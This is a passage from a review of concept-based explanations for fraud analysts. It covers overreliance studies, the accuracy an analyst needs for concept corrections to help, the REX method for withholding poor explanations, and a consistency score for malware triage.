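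In fraud detection, unlike in a maze, confirming a concept doesn't confirm the decision. If 15% of the payments in a queue are fraudulent, a payment marked "suspicious email" has a 22% chance of being fraudulent and one without that mark has a 13% chance, based on the rates at which Bento and colleagues' experts marked the concept. An analyst could therefore check this concept perfectly and still know little about whether to approve the payment. She would know more from several concepts together, but some uncertainty would remain because the file doesn't show who made the payment.

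Concept explanations could still help under this argument. Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree, and think an explanation can help by making verification easier, even if it doesn't settle whether the answer is right. They also acknowledge studies in which explanations helped people spot serious errors. A radiologist should be worried by a scan classifier that bases a lung cancer diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. A fraud classifier would make a similarly obvious mistake if it reported "good customer history" for an account opened that morning.

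A more debatable part of the argument is that an explanation of a single decision hardly needs to reflect the model's reasoning, so long as it helps verify the answer. That is true of the maze, where a valid path is useful however the model found it. In fraud detection, the analyst can't fully verify the answer, so she has to decide how far to trust the score. Finding that the email is ordinary should lower her trust only if the score depended on the email. Consistency between the explanation and the classifier therefore matters more when she is less able to verify the decision itself.

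Fok and Weld limit their claim to people making individual decisions. They accept that explanations may help developers debug a model or auditors examine it, so a fraud team might have good reason to train concepts even if its analysts decided no better with them.

### What checking costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people agree with a model's wrong answers less often (that is, overrely on it less) when checking takes little effort. They propose that people choose, perhaps without noticing, between checking the model, doing the task alone and accepting its answer without checking, and that they check when the benefit seems worth the effort. Earlier researchers had often blamed overreliance on cognitive biases.

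In five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 participants had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people overrelied equally with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, the explanation reduced overreliance, because checking it took much less effort than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to check and when participants earned more for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

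A maze has a definite answer that anyone can check, so these effects may not be the same size for fraud. But by the same argument, an analyst will probably check "malformed address", because that takes seconds and the full review takes close to a minute. Checking "nothing suspicious" takes no less effort than the full review, so she may well accept it without checking. That would make the explanation harmful when a payment's fraud score is wrongly low.

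Analysts' incentives also affect whether they check the explanations. An analyst with an hourly target for reviewed payments has less reason to check than one whose manager tracks missed fraud, so two companies could use the same explanations and get different results.

### Correcting a concept

An analyst's correction can help or harm a bottleneck's decision. The payment in the worked example is fraudulent and has a fraud probability of 0.65. If the analyst confirms "suspicious payment", that concept's score rises from 0.4 to 1 and the fraud probability rises to 0.82. If she instead wrongly marks "good customer history" as present, that concept's score rises from 0.3 to 1, the fraud probability falls to 0.31, and the classifier approves the payment.

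Published gains from such corrections often come from simulations, in which a program replaces the predicted concepts with the true labels. The gains can be large. In Margeloiu's knee experiment, the error was 0.44 with predicted concepts and 0.16 with true ones. But these simulations assume that the person correcting the concepts never makes a mistake. Corrections can also make decisions worse if the concept scores leak information.

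Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to mark the concepts they saw in photographs. The study used only photographs for which the true concept labels gave the highest score to the class the model had predicted, so a participant who marked every concept correctly would have matched the model every time. Participants' marks matched it only 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Errors in recognising concepts therefore accounted for the whole shortfall of about 36 percentage points. The test wasn't quite an intervention, because participants marked the concepts from scratch instead of correcting the model's predictions, and the goal was to match the model, not to find the right answer. But it shows how much a simulation with perfect labels can overstate the benefit of intervening.

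A simple calculation shows how accurate an analyst has to be. Suppose a concept's score c is well calibrated. The average squared error of this score is c(1 − c), which is never more than 0.25. If the analyst replaces the score with 1 or 0 and is right with probability a, the average squared error becomes 1 − a. Replacing the score therefore reduces the error only if

1 − a < c(1 − c)

An analyst who is right less than 75% of the time can't meet this condition for any score. On average, an analyst who is right 80% of the time improves scores between about 0.28 and 0.72 but makes scores outside that range worse. Real analysts may do better than this if they correct concepts only when they are sure.

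The software could also combine the two judgements instead of discarding the model's. If the analyst says that the concept is present and her mistakes are independent of the model's, the new score should be

a · c / [ a · c + (1 − a)(1 − c) ]

In the example, the analyst wrongly marks "good customer history" as present. If she is right about such concepts 75% of the time, the concept's score rises from 0.3 to 0.56 instead of to 1. The raw decision score falls to about 0.08, which is still just enough to reject the fraudulent payment.

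An analyst rarely has time to check every concept, so the software could suggest starting with the one whose uncertainty contributes most to the uncertainty of the decision. This is the concept with the largest w² · c(1 − c), where w is its decision weight and c is its score. For the example payment, this value is 0.64 for "suspicious email", 0.54 for "suspicious payment" and 0.84 for "good customer history". The software would therefore suggest checking the customer's history first, although that concept has the lowest score c of the three. The analyst's corrections can later serve as training labels, as in JOEL.

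### Withholding poor explanations

A poor explanation wastes the analyst's time and may lead her to accept a wrong decision. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should withhold any prediction it can't explain well. Existing systems withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, but an accurate, confident prediction can still have a bad explanation.

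The REX method trains a second classifier, called a rejector, to estimate the quality of each explanation. The rejector receives the feature scores and two automatic measures, one of whether the high-scoring features affect the prediction and one of how stable the explanation is. It learns from explanations that people have labelled good or poor. If the estimated quality is below a threshold, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and leaves the decision to a person.

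Stradiotti and colleagues tested REX on five datasets with simulated human judgements. On the two medical datasets, for example, an explanation's plausibility depended on whether it relied on features that are relevant according to clinical guidelines. The table gives the AUC for separating good explanations from poor ones on three of the five datasets.

| Method | Breast cancer surgery | Sleep or waking | Income |
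|---|---|---|---|
| REX | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| The model's confidence in its prediction | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| How unusual the case is | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| How unusual the explanation is | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

On the sleep data, the model's confidence had an AUC of 0.24 for identifying good explanations, which means that the model tended to be more confident when its explanation was poor. An analyst who used confidence to decide which explanations to trust would have chosen badly.

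REX's lead is harder to interpret because REX receives as input the two automatic measures used to label explanations as poor. An explanation was labelled poor if it scored among the worst 10% on either measure, so part of REX's task was to recover the labels from the scores that defined them. The methods based on confidence and unusual cases had no access to those scores. Stradiotti and colleagues have also collected 1,050 explanations with five human judgements each, which allow a more realistic test.

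REX works with feature scores, but a fraud team could train a rejector for concepts in the same way. Useful inputs would include whether the concepts imply a different decision from the classifier's and whether they break one of the team's logical rules. The labels could come from analysts' corrections. The team would probably do better to withhold only the explanation and still show the score, because analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study decided fastest and had the lowest regret when they saw only the score.

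### A consistency check for malware

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) applies similar ideas to the work of investigators who receive more suspicious Windows files than they can examine. A classifier ranks each week's files by how likely they are to be malicious, and an explanation tool lists the features that contributed most. An investigator can't do much with a feature such as an imported function, so the system translates the features into named behaviours from two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK and the Malware Behavior Catalog.

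It then compares these behaviours with a reference list for the same file, produced by an automatic analysis tool. If A is the set of behaviours from the explanation and B is the reference set, the consistency score is

2 · (number of behaviours in both A and B) / (number in A + number in B)

If the explanation points to three behaviours, the reference lists four, and two appear in both, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. When none of the top features corresponds to a behaviour, the system reports that it can't interpret the explanation and gives no score, which is more useful to an investigator than a forced label.

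A high score shows only that the explanation is plausible. For example, a legitimate backup program may encrypt and copy files. If the classifier calls it malicious and the explanation correctly lists both behaviours, the explanation will score highly even though the decision is wrong. Alharbi and Syed make the same point, and plan to measure whether the score separates right decisions from wrong ones among the highest-ranked files. They also plan to repeat the comparison with the links between features and behaviours shuffled, to measure how much agreement arises by chance.

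The paper describes the design and the planned tests but reports no results. The classifier isn't trained on the behaviours, so this is a post-hoc explanation translated into concepts. The tests may not involve any investigators, because expert review depends on ethical approval.

### Use in live systems

The merchant in the two fraud experiments was already using its classifier on real payments, and the three participating analysts were the company's entire staff for this work. But the explanations were part of an experiment on payments from late 2019. The published results for JOEL and ConceptDistil measure predictions on past payments, not the decisions of analysts working through a live queue.

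The interviews by Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that live use could differ from the experiment. The analysts said that managers change their priorities with the client and the season, so speed may matter more around Black Friday than in an ordinary week. One analyst found the experiment less stressful than real work because there were fewer payments to review in the time. At least some also checked the feature values in the explanations, which they might not have done on a normal day.

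In live work, unlike in the experiment, analysts also get regular feedback on their mistakes. Over several months, they could learn which concepts to trust and which to ignore. A company could measure this by showing explanations on a random half of the review queue and comparing regret and decision time between the halves once chargebacks have arrived.
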